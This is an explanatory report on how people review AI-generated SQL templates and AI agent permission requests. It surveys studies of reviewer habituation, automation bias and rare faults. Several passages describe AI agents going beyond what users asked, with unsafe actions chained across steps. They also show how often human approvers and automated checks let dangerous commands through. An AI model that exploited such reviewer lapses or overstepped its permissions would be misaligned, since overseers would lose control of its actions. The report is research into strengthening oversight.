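A review screen could show more than SQL and a result. A third fault, in addition to the missing refunds and the loose match on region names, helps in comparing the options. If someone tries to fix the revenue query by joining each order to its refunds, a $100 order with two $10 refunds appears twice in the joined table. The query then counts $200 of sales and $20 of refunds, and returns $180 instead of the correct $80.

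| Display | Refunds left out | North includes the Northeast | Order counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Visible only to someone who knows about the refunds table | Visible to someone who reads SQL | Easy to miss |
| Plain-language restatement | Visible if it names the tables and columns, and the reader knows the rule | Visible if it says "begins with" | Easy to miss |
| Intermediate tables | Visible only to someone who expects a refunds step | Visible if the instance is for the North | Visible |
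| Results for contrasting values | Visible if someone knows the right answer | Visible if one of the values is North | Visible if a test order has two refunds |
| Diff against an approved template | Visible if the approved template subtracts refunds | Visible if the approved template matches names exactly | Visible if the approved template avoids it |

**SQL** is the only one of these that shows exactly what the database will run, but even experts misread it. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, give the example of a query meant to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. It lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. If Alice Smith has a cat and Alice Jones has a dog, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both. When Zhong and colleagues re-examined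 240 questions from Spider, a public benchmark with SQL written by database experts, they corrected the SQL for 61.

**A plain-language restatement** lets people who don't read SQL review a query, but its value depends on how the software produces it. A language model might summarise the revenue query as "Calculates net revenue for the West in September", which repeats the misleading column name and leaves out the arithmetic. If the same model wrote the query and used the wrong definition of "net revenue", its explanation will probably contain the same error. One participant in Gu and colleagues' study used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. His expectation was wrong in the same way as the AI's analysis, so the result matched and he accepted it.

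*SQLucid* (2024) describes a safer method. The software splits the SQL into clauses and translates each one with fixed rules, so the description reflects the actual query rather than the intended one. For the revenue query, this would give something like "In table orders, keep the records where the region is West" and then "Return the sum of the amount". A finance manager might well notice that neither step mentions refunds. In the paper's example, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022 and finds a step that reads "Keep the records where month is January". She corrects that step and adds one for the year, and the software rewrites the SQL.

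In a study of SQLucid with 30 participants, half of whom had never used SQL, 85% of the tasks completed with the tool were correct, compared with 67% and 56% for two other interactive tools. The 85% includes queries that were correct from the start, so it is a poor measure of how many faults people caught. In an earlier study, Ning and colleagues tested versions of the same two other tools using only faulty queries, and neither was significantly better than editing the SQL directly. Participants with step-by-step explanations repaired 56% of queries, and those with no aid repaired 55%. Most participants thought the explanations helped them find errors, but half thought they were no use for fixing them. An approver can reject a query without fixing it, so explanations may help approvers more than the repair rates suggest.

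Giving reviewers more text doesn't necessarily help them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted incomes or reoffending using an AI model's predictions. Adding analyses written by a language model didn't significantly change how accurate people were or how much they relied on the AI. These tasks are quite different from checking a query, but the result is a reason to test whether explanations help reviewers before relying on them.

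**Intermediate tables** show the data after each step. SQLucid produces them by running the query up to the selected step, so a reviewer can see if an order appears twice after a join. They also reveal facts about the data that the code doesn't. One task in Gu and colleagues' study was to list the top-rated Nivea products, and the AI had missed everything under the separate brand name "Nivea Men". Some participants spotted this in the data table. The main drawback is size, since nobody can read through a million orders and the first screenful may contain no order with two refunds. Some participants also distrusted the tables because they couldn't tell how the AI had produced them.

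**Results for contrasting values** can make a fault obvious, provided that someone picks the right values. Zhong and colleagues automated this in a system called APEL. A language model writes several versions of a query, and the software searches for a tiny database, with at most 30 records, on which the versions give different results. A person reads the question and the database and picks the right result. For each version of the query, the software then updates its estimate:

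new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if that version is right

Suppose the software gives a 70% probability to the version of the revenue query that ignores refunds and 30% to one that subtracts them. It shows the finance manager one order for $100 and one refund of $10, and she chooses $90 over $100 as the correct result. If she picks the right result 90% of the time, the probability that the second version is correct rises to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 79%. A second test with the same outcome would raise it to about 97% if her mistakes are independent. A database with no refunds would be useless because both versions would return $100, so the software looks for a database on which the most likely versions give different results.

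Eleven people who couldn't program used APEL on the 240 benchmark questions, and the queries selected from their answers were right 75% of the time. The experts who wrote the benchmark's SQL were also right 75% of the time, and the model's own first choice was right 59% of the time. Two of the researchers had used APEL to decide which answers counted as correct, which may have favoured it a little.

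APEL can only choose among the versions the model writes, and it removes from the test database any table that none of them uses. If every version ignored refunds, the finance manager would see a table of orders and no sign that refunds existed. So somebody who knows the business should supply a few test cases of their own, such as the month of the recall.

**A diff against an approved template** reduces what the reviewer has to read. If the retailer already had a correct query for net revenue by region, a new candidate for net revenue by store should differ only in the grouping, so a missing subtraction would stand out. But a diff draws attention away from what the two queries share. If both ignore refunds, the diff won't show the error. If only the approved template ignores them, the correct candidate will look wrong, and a reviewer might "fix" it to match.

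*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) suggests also showing the reviewer what information the AI lacked. Its system drafts software design documents and is instructed to leave a visible marker wherever information is missing, instead of filling the gap with something plausible. For the revenue query, the marker might read "No definition of net revenue found; used the sum of order amounts." This would take the analyst straight to the fault. But it only works if the model detects that the definition is missing, and it may not do so when there is a column called `amount`.

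### Who is able to judge

A reviewer who knows only the business rule or only SQL can't approve a query template alone with much confidence. The person who knows that net revenue excludes refunds probably works in finance and may not read SQL, and the analyst who reads SQL may never have heard the rule.

People who can't read the code can still find faults if the display shows the work in a form they understand. One participant in Gu and colleagues' study, who had never written code, found the source of a problem in a hotel ranking by looking through the data tables. Another, who found the AI's written explanation easier to follow than its code, noticed that the AI had misinterpreted a column in the same data. A third didn't know Python, so he planned the analysis in SQL and compared his steps with the AI's explanation. Some tools don't suit everyone in this group. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) lets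 users narrow down a set of possible queries by choosing between them based on how they differ, but all 12 people in its study had to know some SQL to interpret the queries.

Two-role approval divides the decision between people with different knowledge. In the workflow that Klatt and colleagues introduced at a large industrial company, automatic checks first look for invented component names and unfilled sections in the AI-generated document. The architect responsible for the document then approves its diagrams and the reasoning behind its decisions. Finally, the chief architect or the system's owner approves how the system fits with the company's others. Until a person has reviewed the document, it carries a label naming the AI agent that generated it.

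For the revenue query, someone from finance would approve the rule: net revenue is sales minus refunds, the West's figure for September is $940,000, and an order for $100 with two refunds of $10 counts as $80. The finance reviewer wouldn't need to see any SQL. The analyst would then approve the implementation after checking that the query reproduces those figures and gives sensible answers for the North, for a month with no orders, and for any other values that the blanks allow. By comparing the results with the finance figures, the analyst would find the missing refunds the first time she ran the query.

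A second reviewer helps by knowing things the first doesn't. Suppose ten candidates are faulty, six because they break a business rule and four because of SQL mistakes. If the finance reviewer catches five of the six and the analyst catches three of the four, together they catch eight. Two analysts who don't know the business rules can't catch more than four, however carefully they work. They may catch fewer if each assumes the other has checked.

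Klatt and colleagues compared unreviewed AI drafts with documents written by people. They scored structure and completeness, not whether the design decisions were right, and they didn't measure whether two-role approval catches more faults. The AI drafts scored higher and varied much less in quality. In interviews, 11 of 13 practitioners said they wouldn't accept AI output that no person had reviewed, and one warned that polished drafts could lead reviewers to skip the review. A generated query with tidy formatting and a column named `net_revenue` carries the same risk.

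A second reviewer also adds to the cost, so it makes the most sense for templates that will run often or whose errors are expensive. Some candidates may not need a full second review. Once finance has approved a definition of net revenue, an analyst can check later queries against it and go back to finance only when a candidate uses a new business term. This requires a record of what each person approved, which Snowflake's format lacks. Maria Keller's name on a query, for example, doesn't show whether she approved the definition of net revenue or only the SQL.

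## Evidence that reviewers stop checking

A reviewer who knows the business rule and has a display that shows the fault can still approve the query because she hardly looked at it. Psychologists have studied such lapses for decades among pilots, doctors and web users, and newer experiments involve people who supervise AI agents. None of the experiments below measured the approval of query templates, so how well their results apply here depends on why people missed the faults.

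### Four causes of a missed fault

A busy reviewer's lapse can have at least four causes, though people tend to call any such lapse "fatigue". Two of these causes, ordinary tiredness and habituation, are sources of approval fatigue. Habituation means responding less to a signal the more often it appears. An analyst who has accepted 40 similar suggestions may give the next one less attention, even if she's rested and has plenty of time.

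Reviewers also miss faults because faults are rare. If the last 200 queries were fine, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be fine too, so she stops looking sooner and needs stronger evidence before she objects.

Automation bias can occur even when the queue is short and the reviewer hasn't seen a run of good queries. For example, an analyst who would remember to account for refunds when writing a revenue query herself may overlook them when she starts from a finished one.

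Unlike the other three, time pressure and incentives can lead reviewers to skip a check deliberately. The analyst may know that a proper check takes 25 minutes and skip it because her manager counts how many templates she approves.

| Cause | When the catch rate should fall | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After many similar requests | Fewer requests, or requests that look different |
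| Rare faults | When few candidates are faulty, even in a short queue | Meeting faults more often |
| Automation bias | From the first candidate, compared with people who work without the suggestion | Working out an answer before seeing the machine's |
| Time pressure and incentives | Near deadlines, or when the employer rewards speed | More time, or different targets |

Which of these remedies helps depends on why the reviewer isn't checking. A shorter queue does little for an analyst who trusts the heading "net_revenue" without checking it on the first query of the day, and an analyst who is paid per approval won't necessarily spend extra time checking.

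### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a large experiment on permission prompts. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command. Anthropic was about to replace most of these prompts with a language model that allows safe commands and blocks risky ones, and it wanted to know whether the model would be at least as safe as a typical user.

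The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only to be about coding. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

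The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's performance stayed the same.

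The decline is what habituation predicts, but it accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, the group would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than 870 people would still have approved one. Perhaps the testers were already habituated from years of clicking through prompts. They may also have trusted the agent, or cared little about what happened in an environment that wasn't theirs.

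The decline has other possible explanations. A tester who has answered 50 prompts has also seen 50 harmless commands, so a dangerous one is more of a surprise. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If fast clickers got through more prompts, the testers who saw it late would include more careless people, and their catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined.

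With 1,053 people, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The design is a bigger source of doubt. Each person saw one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a few testers would catch almost all such commands or every tester would catch a small share. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The company was also justifying a product change, and it used commands that it called clearly dangerous.

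The result is even harder to apply to templates. The text of a dangerous command usually shows the danger, but nothing in the revenue query shows that a refunds table exists, so template reviewers could do worse. They could also do better, because a candidate template can wait until the reviewer has time to check it. The automated check is less useful for templates than its 89% suggests, because it looks for commands that destroy data, can't be undone or reach outside the user's environment. The faulty revenue query only reads data, so it would probably pass.

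Anthropic had earlier published less favourable figures in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode's check missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that the check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

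In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. His post is informed criticism rather than a replication, and no independent team appears to have published one.

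The closest independent experiment gives a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

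Some of the approvals in that experiment may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. If that action is excluded, people blocked about 68% of the bad requests. The sessions were short, the descriptions were in plain language, and bad requests were common. Anthropic's 13.6% therefore applies to one kind of prompt in one setting, and people can do far better in others.

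### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve without reading. That may be right, but the approval rate can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

The table shows three reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. All three approve 970.

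| Reviewer | Bad requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 13.6% of bad requests | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Rejects 30 requests at random | 1 | 29 | 29 |

An approval rate becomes more informative once somebody knows how many candidates are faulty. Reviewers can't catch more faults than the number of candidates they reject or correct, so:

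catch rate ≤ share rejected or corrected / share faulty

Reviewers who reject or correct only 3% of candidates can catch at most 15% of the faulty ones if 20% of candidates are faulty. If 1% are faulty, they could be catching all of them.

Another reason changes in the approval rate are hard to interpret is that many users no longer see some of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The approval rate can therefore move in either direction without anyone changing how closely they read. The remaining requests will be riskier if people mostly silence prompts for harmless commands, and the remaining users will be more careful if the least careful people silence everything.

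Users who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as modest.

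Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. If reviewing a template is more like reviewing a plan, the figures on permission requests may understate how carefully people review templates.

A plan and a template each describe a procedure that will run later, and the reviewer can usually take her time over either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users edit an AI assistant's plan and then approve or change each action as it comes up. Approving a template resembles the planning stage, but no one approves the individual actions afterwards.

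However, someone reviewing a plan usually knows what she wants from it because she has just asked for it, while someone reviewing a template has to apply the company's definitions and consider what other people will ask.

The 39% rejection rate for plans may also have causes other than closer reading. Plans may be worse than individual commands, since a plan can go wrong in many places. Users may also reject a plan that matches their original request because seeing it changed their minds or reminded them of a requirement they forgot to mention. For example, a reviewer might reject 90% of unsuitable proposals and 1% of suitable ones. If 2% of commands and 43% of plans are unsuitable, she would reject about 3% of the commands and 39% of the plans while checking both with the same care. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know why users rejected the plans.

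Even a close reading of an agent's plan may not tell a reviewer what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A query template has an advantage here if the system runs the approved SQL unchanged, because the reviewer can read exactly what will run.

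### Repeated prompts

Older evidence on habituation comes from software warnings. Ignoring a warning isn't quite the same as carelessly approving a template, because a warning signals that something may be wrong, while a candidate template normally comes with no such signal.

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and high doses, but doctors can override the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them.

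Like the 97% approval rate, these figures reflect both carelessness and good judgement. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians overrode just over half. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate, so the software didn't need to show roughly half of the alerts that clinicians overrode.

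*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) helps to separate the effect of repetition from that of workload. It analysed how primary care clinicians responded to reminders about good practice. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

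Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that workload itself made a difference, or that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that repetition matters more than workload. This is relevant to the Snowflake suggestions that return after a reviewer dismisses them, since the reviewer learns from each return that the suggestion isn't worth reading.

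Warnings sometimes work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning was about a problem with a site's encryption certificate, Firefox users ignored a third and Chrome users ignored 70%.

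The two browsers have different users, so the gap can't be attributed to design alone. Habituation may have contributed, because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome would warn her again. But people heeded most of the malware warnings even though they saw warnings of some kind all the time. Habituation is therefore not inevitable, and it depends partly on how often a warning is justified.

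In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests from AI agents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about them over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

Respondents who had become less careful may still have checked some requests more closely than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how carefully people checked. Such selective checking also suggests a problem for templates, because a candidate that needs close reading looks like all the others. The faulty revenue query, for example, doesn't delete anything, and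 it answers a question that managers ask every month.

### Rare faults

A reviewer can become worse at catching rare faults without being tired or bored. Signal detection theory, a standard way to model decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose that each query gives the reviewer an overall impression of how suspicious it looks. On her scale, sound queries average 0 and faulty ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects every query above some cut-off. If *p* is the share of queries that are faulty and she considers a missed fault as bad as a false rejection, the cut-off that minimises her mistakes is:

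cut-off = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Share of queries that are faulty | Best cut-off | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability to tell good queries from bad is the same in every row. When faults are rare, most queries that look slightly odd are sound, so she lets them pass.

This leniency makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If a missed fault does *k* times as much harm as a false rejection, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes (1 − *p*)/(*pk*). With 1% of queries faulty and *k* at 99, the best cut-off is 1.0 again and the catch rate returns to 84%. A faulty template repeats its error, while rejecting a sound one usually just leaves the system generating answers as before, so *k* can easily be large. An analyst who approves templates the way she approves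 single answers would then be too lenient, even if her approach is sensible for single answers.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

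Some of these misses were slips that people could have corrected. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants change an answer after giving it, and found far fewer misses. A template reviewer can also go back, at least until she closes the page, so she may make fewer such misses than participants in the original experiment. However, the tools in the pictures were visible, and she may need to notice something missing from the SQL.

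Making faults more common doesn't solve the problem if people can't recognise them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it copied in data that the user had said not to share. With an ordinary prompt that described only the next action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

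Missing information can explain that result, but rarity and a long session cannot. Approvals fell to 32.5% when people also saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when the screen linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The difference between these two displays could be due to chance.

| Experiment | Bad requests per person | Bad requests caught | Sound requests refused |
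|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a session, often after dozens of prompts | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

People caught far more in the experiments where bad requests were common, as the theory predicts. But the tasks, participants and prompts also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity. A comparison within Yan's experiment doesn't support the theory. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This raised the share of bad requests among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked slightly fewer of them (53.9%). Rarity may matter mostly when faults are much less common, such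 as one in a hundred.

### Trust in the machine's suggestion

An experiment that measures automation bias needs a group that works without the machine. Otherwise, a mistake could be one that people would have made anyway. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review of Frequency, Effect Mediators, and Mitigators*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare. They pooled the few that allowed a direct comparison and found that people who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received none. If unaided clinicians got 20 of 100 such cases wrong, clinicians given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong.

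That increase is much smaller than one might expect from the testers' 86.4% miss rate. The review also found that decision support usually improved performance overall, so the harm comes from the minority of cases in which the advice is wrong, which are the cases an approval gate is meant to catch.

The closest equivalent for queries is an experiment by Ipeirotis and Zheng, in which people who edited AI-written SQL did worse than those who wrote their own. The result is consistent with automation bias but could be due to chance.

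People miss more of an automated system's failures when it is consistently reliable. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), describes an experiment in which participants flew a simulated aircraft while also watching an automated system for failures. They noticed about 33% of the failures when the system was consistently reliable and about 82% when its reliability varied. The problem disappeared when monitoring was their only task.

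The review found such lapses among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple training or instructions don't prevent them. Its results suggest that an analyst who reviews candidates between meetings, or while answering messages, is more prone to these lapses than one who spends an uninterrupted hour on them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the visible tests but contained a hidden error that the researchers had planted. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results.

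In 65 of the 71 cases where people failed to fix an error, they went beyond the required test by reading the code, rerunning it or questioning the agent. But in 23 cases they checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. When people failed to fix an error and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were four or five out of five.

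One of the hidden errors was nearly the same as the retailer's. The task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. People fixed this error 75% of the time, the best result for any task, compared with 8% on the hardest task. The task description mentioned refunds, and testing a charge with an equal refund would show the error immediately, because the balance should be zero. So people can catch this kind of error fairly often if they know the rule.

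A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit with trust recovering after a single success, but the second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The same experiment also provides evidence against a steady decline. After three of the six tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed then rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of this improvement, and six tasks are far fewer than 50 prompts. Still, the result shows that people can improve during a session when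 they find out what they missed, though template reviewers seldom get that feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising AI gradually erodes the skills needed to supervise it, because people get less practice at doing the work. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a process she may not be following. Their argument draws on other research and reports no new measurements. For templates, the worry is that an analyst who has spent two years approving SQL may no longer remember which tables cause problems.

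### Time pressure and deliberate shortcuts

Some people stop checking because they decide it isn't worth the effort. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests. A third does read them and finds it exhausting.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval; the alternative, according to the paper, was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of those, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do, such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A better display would help only with the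 uninformative prompts, because nobody looks at the display once approval is automatic.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the task seemed unimportant. One participant in the experiment said they put in less effort because its tasks felt low-stakes. The same could be true of Anthropic's testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Their 13.6% may partly measure how little people check when a mistake wouldn't affect them.

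That possibility matters for template review because a bad template often harms someone other than the reviewer. The analyst spends the 25 minutes, but the managers who use the figure benefit. If she also has a target for the number of approvals, as at the software company that aimed to double its completed pull requests, reviewing carefully makes the target harder to meet.

There is less direct evidence for time pressure than for the other causes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The extra time may have helped them find the error, but fixing it also took time. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to assign different deadlines at random, and none of the studies of AI agents described here did so.

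### Reviewers who reject too much

Making reviewers more suspicious can also lead them to refuse sound requests. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompt with the display that linked the evidence, people approved fewer unsafe requests, but the share of sound requests they refused rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. That trade-off looks good when half the requests are unsafe, as in the experiment, but less favorable when only 3% are.

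Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 requests, 30 of them unsafe. With the ordinary prompt, people would approve about 17 unsafe requests and refuse about 81 sound ones. With linked evidence, they would approve about seven unsafe requests and refuse about 137 sound ones. For each additional unsafe request they caught, they would refuse about six more sound ones. People would probably become more lenient as unsafe requests became rarer, so these figures overstate the refusals and very likely the catches too.

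Six interruptions to a programmer's work may be a lot for permission prompts. That many could be reasonable for templates if rejecting a query only means that the system writes a new one next time. Rejection does more harm when the rejected query was right and the newly written ones are often wrong. A reviewer does even more harm by "correcting" a sound query. For example, an analyst who has learned to suspect missing refunds might subtract them from a table that already excludes them, and the retailer would then report $880,000 for the West instead of $940,000.

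Confusion can also make reviewers reject too many changes. Early users of Snowflake's first review screen refused changes they mostly liked because they couldn't tell what they were agreeing to.

People can also correct a machine that rejects too much. The model in Yan's second group sent ten actions to people for approval, including three that the task required. If the software had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every bad action but also 27% of the required ones. With people making the final decision, the assistant completed 96.9% of the required actions, but 46.1% of the bad ones also went through. Whether people improved the result depends on how much worse it is to allow a bad action than to block a required one.

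In Anthropic's test, by contrast, human review added almost nothing to the automated check. If either a tester's refusal or a block by the check had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

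On that pattern, human reviewers add most when they have information the software lacks, as an accountant does when she knows the retailer's refund rule. An analyst who only rereads the SQL for mistakes may add less, because GPT-5.4 alone did better than the people in Sullivan and colleagues' test when it had written requirements to work from.

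## Ways to keep review effective, and how to measure it

Researchers have tested several remedies for these lapses, though again not on query templates. Other remedies rest on observation or argument.

### Fewer requests, better chosen

Asking for fewer approvals addresses habituation and time pressure. With 600 minutes a week and 32 candidates, the retailer's analyst can spend at most about 19 minutes on each. If she reviews only the 16 with the largest expected losses, she can spend twice as long on each, but the system keeps answering the other 16 questions with newly generated SQL that nobody has checked. Removing repeats should help most, since the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

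Reviewing related candidates together also saves time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the AI finishes a logical unit of work and shows it all as one diff. Snowflake's users refused a diff of up to 50 changes that they didn't fully understand, so it matters what goes into the batch. If five candidates report net revenue by region, store, product, month and salesperson respectively, the analyst can check the revenue calculation once and then only the grouping in each. But if she misses an error in how the calculation handles refunds, she approves five faulty templates instead of one.

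### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to reduce automation bias by designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of it with AI advice. In the study, 199 paid online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it identified the wrong ingredient to replace.

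Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise their answer, they had to click to see the suggestion, or they waited 30 seconds for it. A comparison group had no AI.

| | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
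| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who saw none, and there was no overall gain. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, this implies that forcing lowered people's accuracy on its good suggestions from roughly 72% to 67%. That trade-off could be acceptable for an approval gate, because approving a faulty template usually does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

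Buçinca and colleagues also found that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and the average ratings were closer than that finding might imply. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.6 out of 5 and the immediate explanations 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Only participants who enjoy effortful thinking rated forcing significantly lower for trust and preference, and forcing helped them most.

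A company that uses forcing for every decision may annoy its most careful reviewers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For templates, those cases would be the candidates that will run often or whose errors would do serious damage.

A review screen could apply the idea by showing the question, hiding the SQL and asking the analyst which tables the answer should use and what figure she expects. If she lists orders and refunds, the missing table will stand out when the SQL appears. If she gets an expected figure of $940,000 from finance, the wrong total will stand out too. But a guess of "about a million" would match the faulty result, so the expected figure has to come from a source other than the query and be precise enough to reveal an error.

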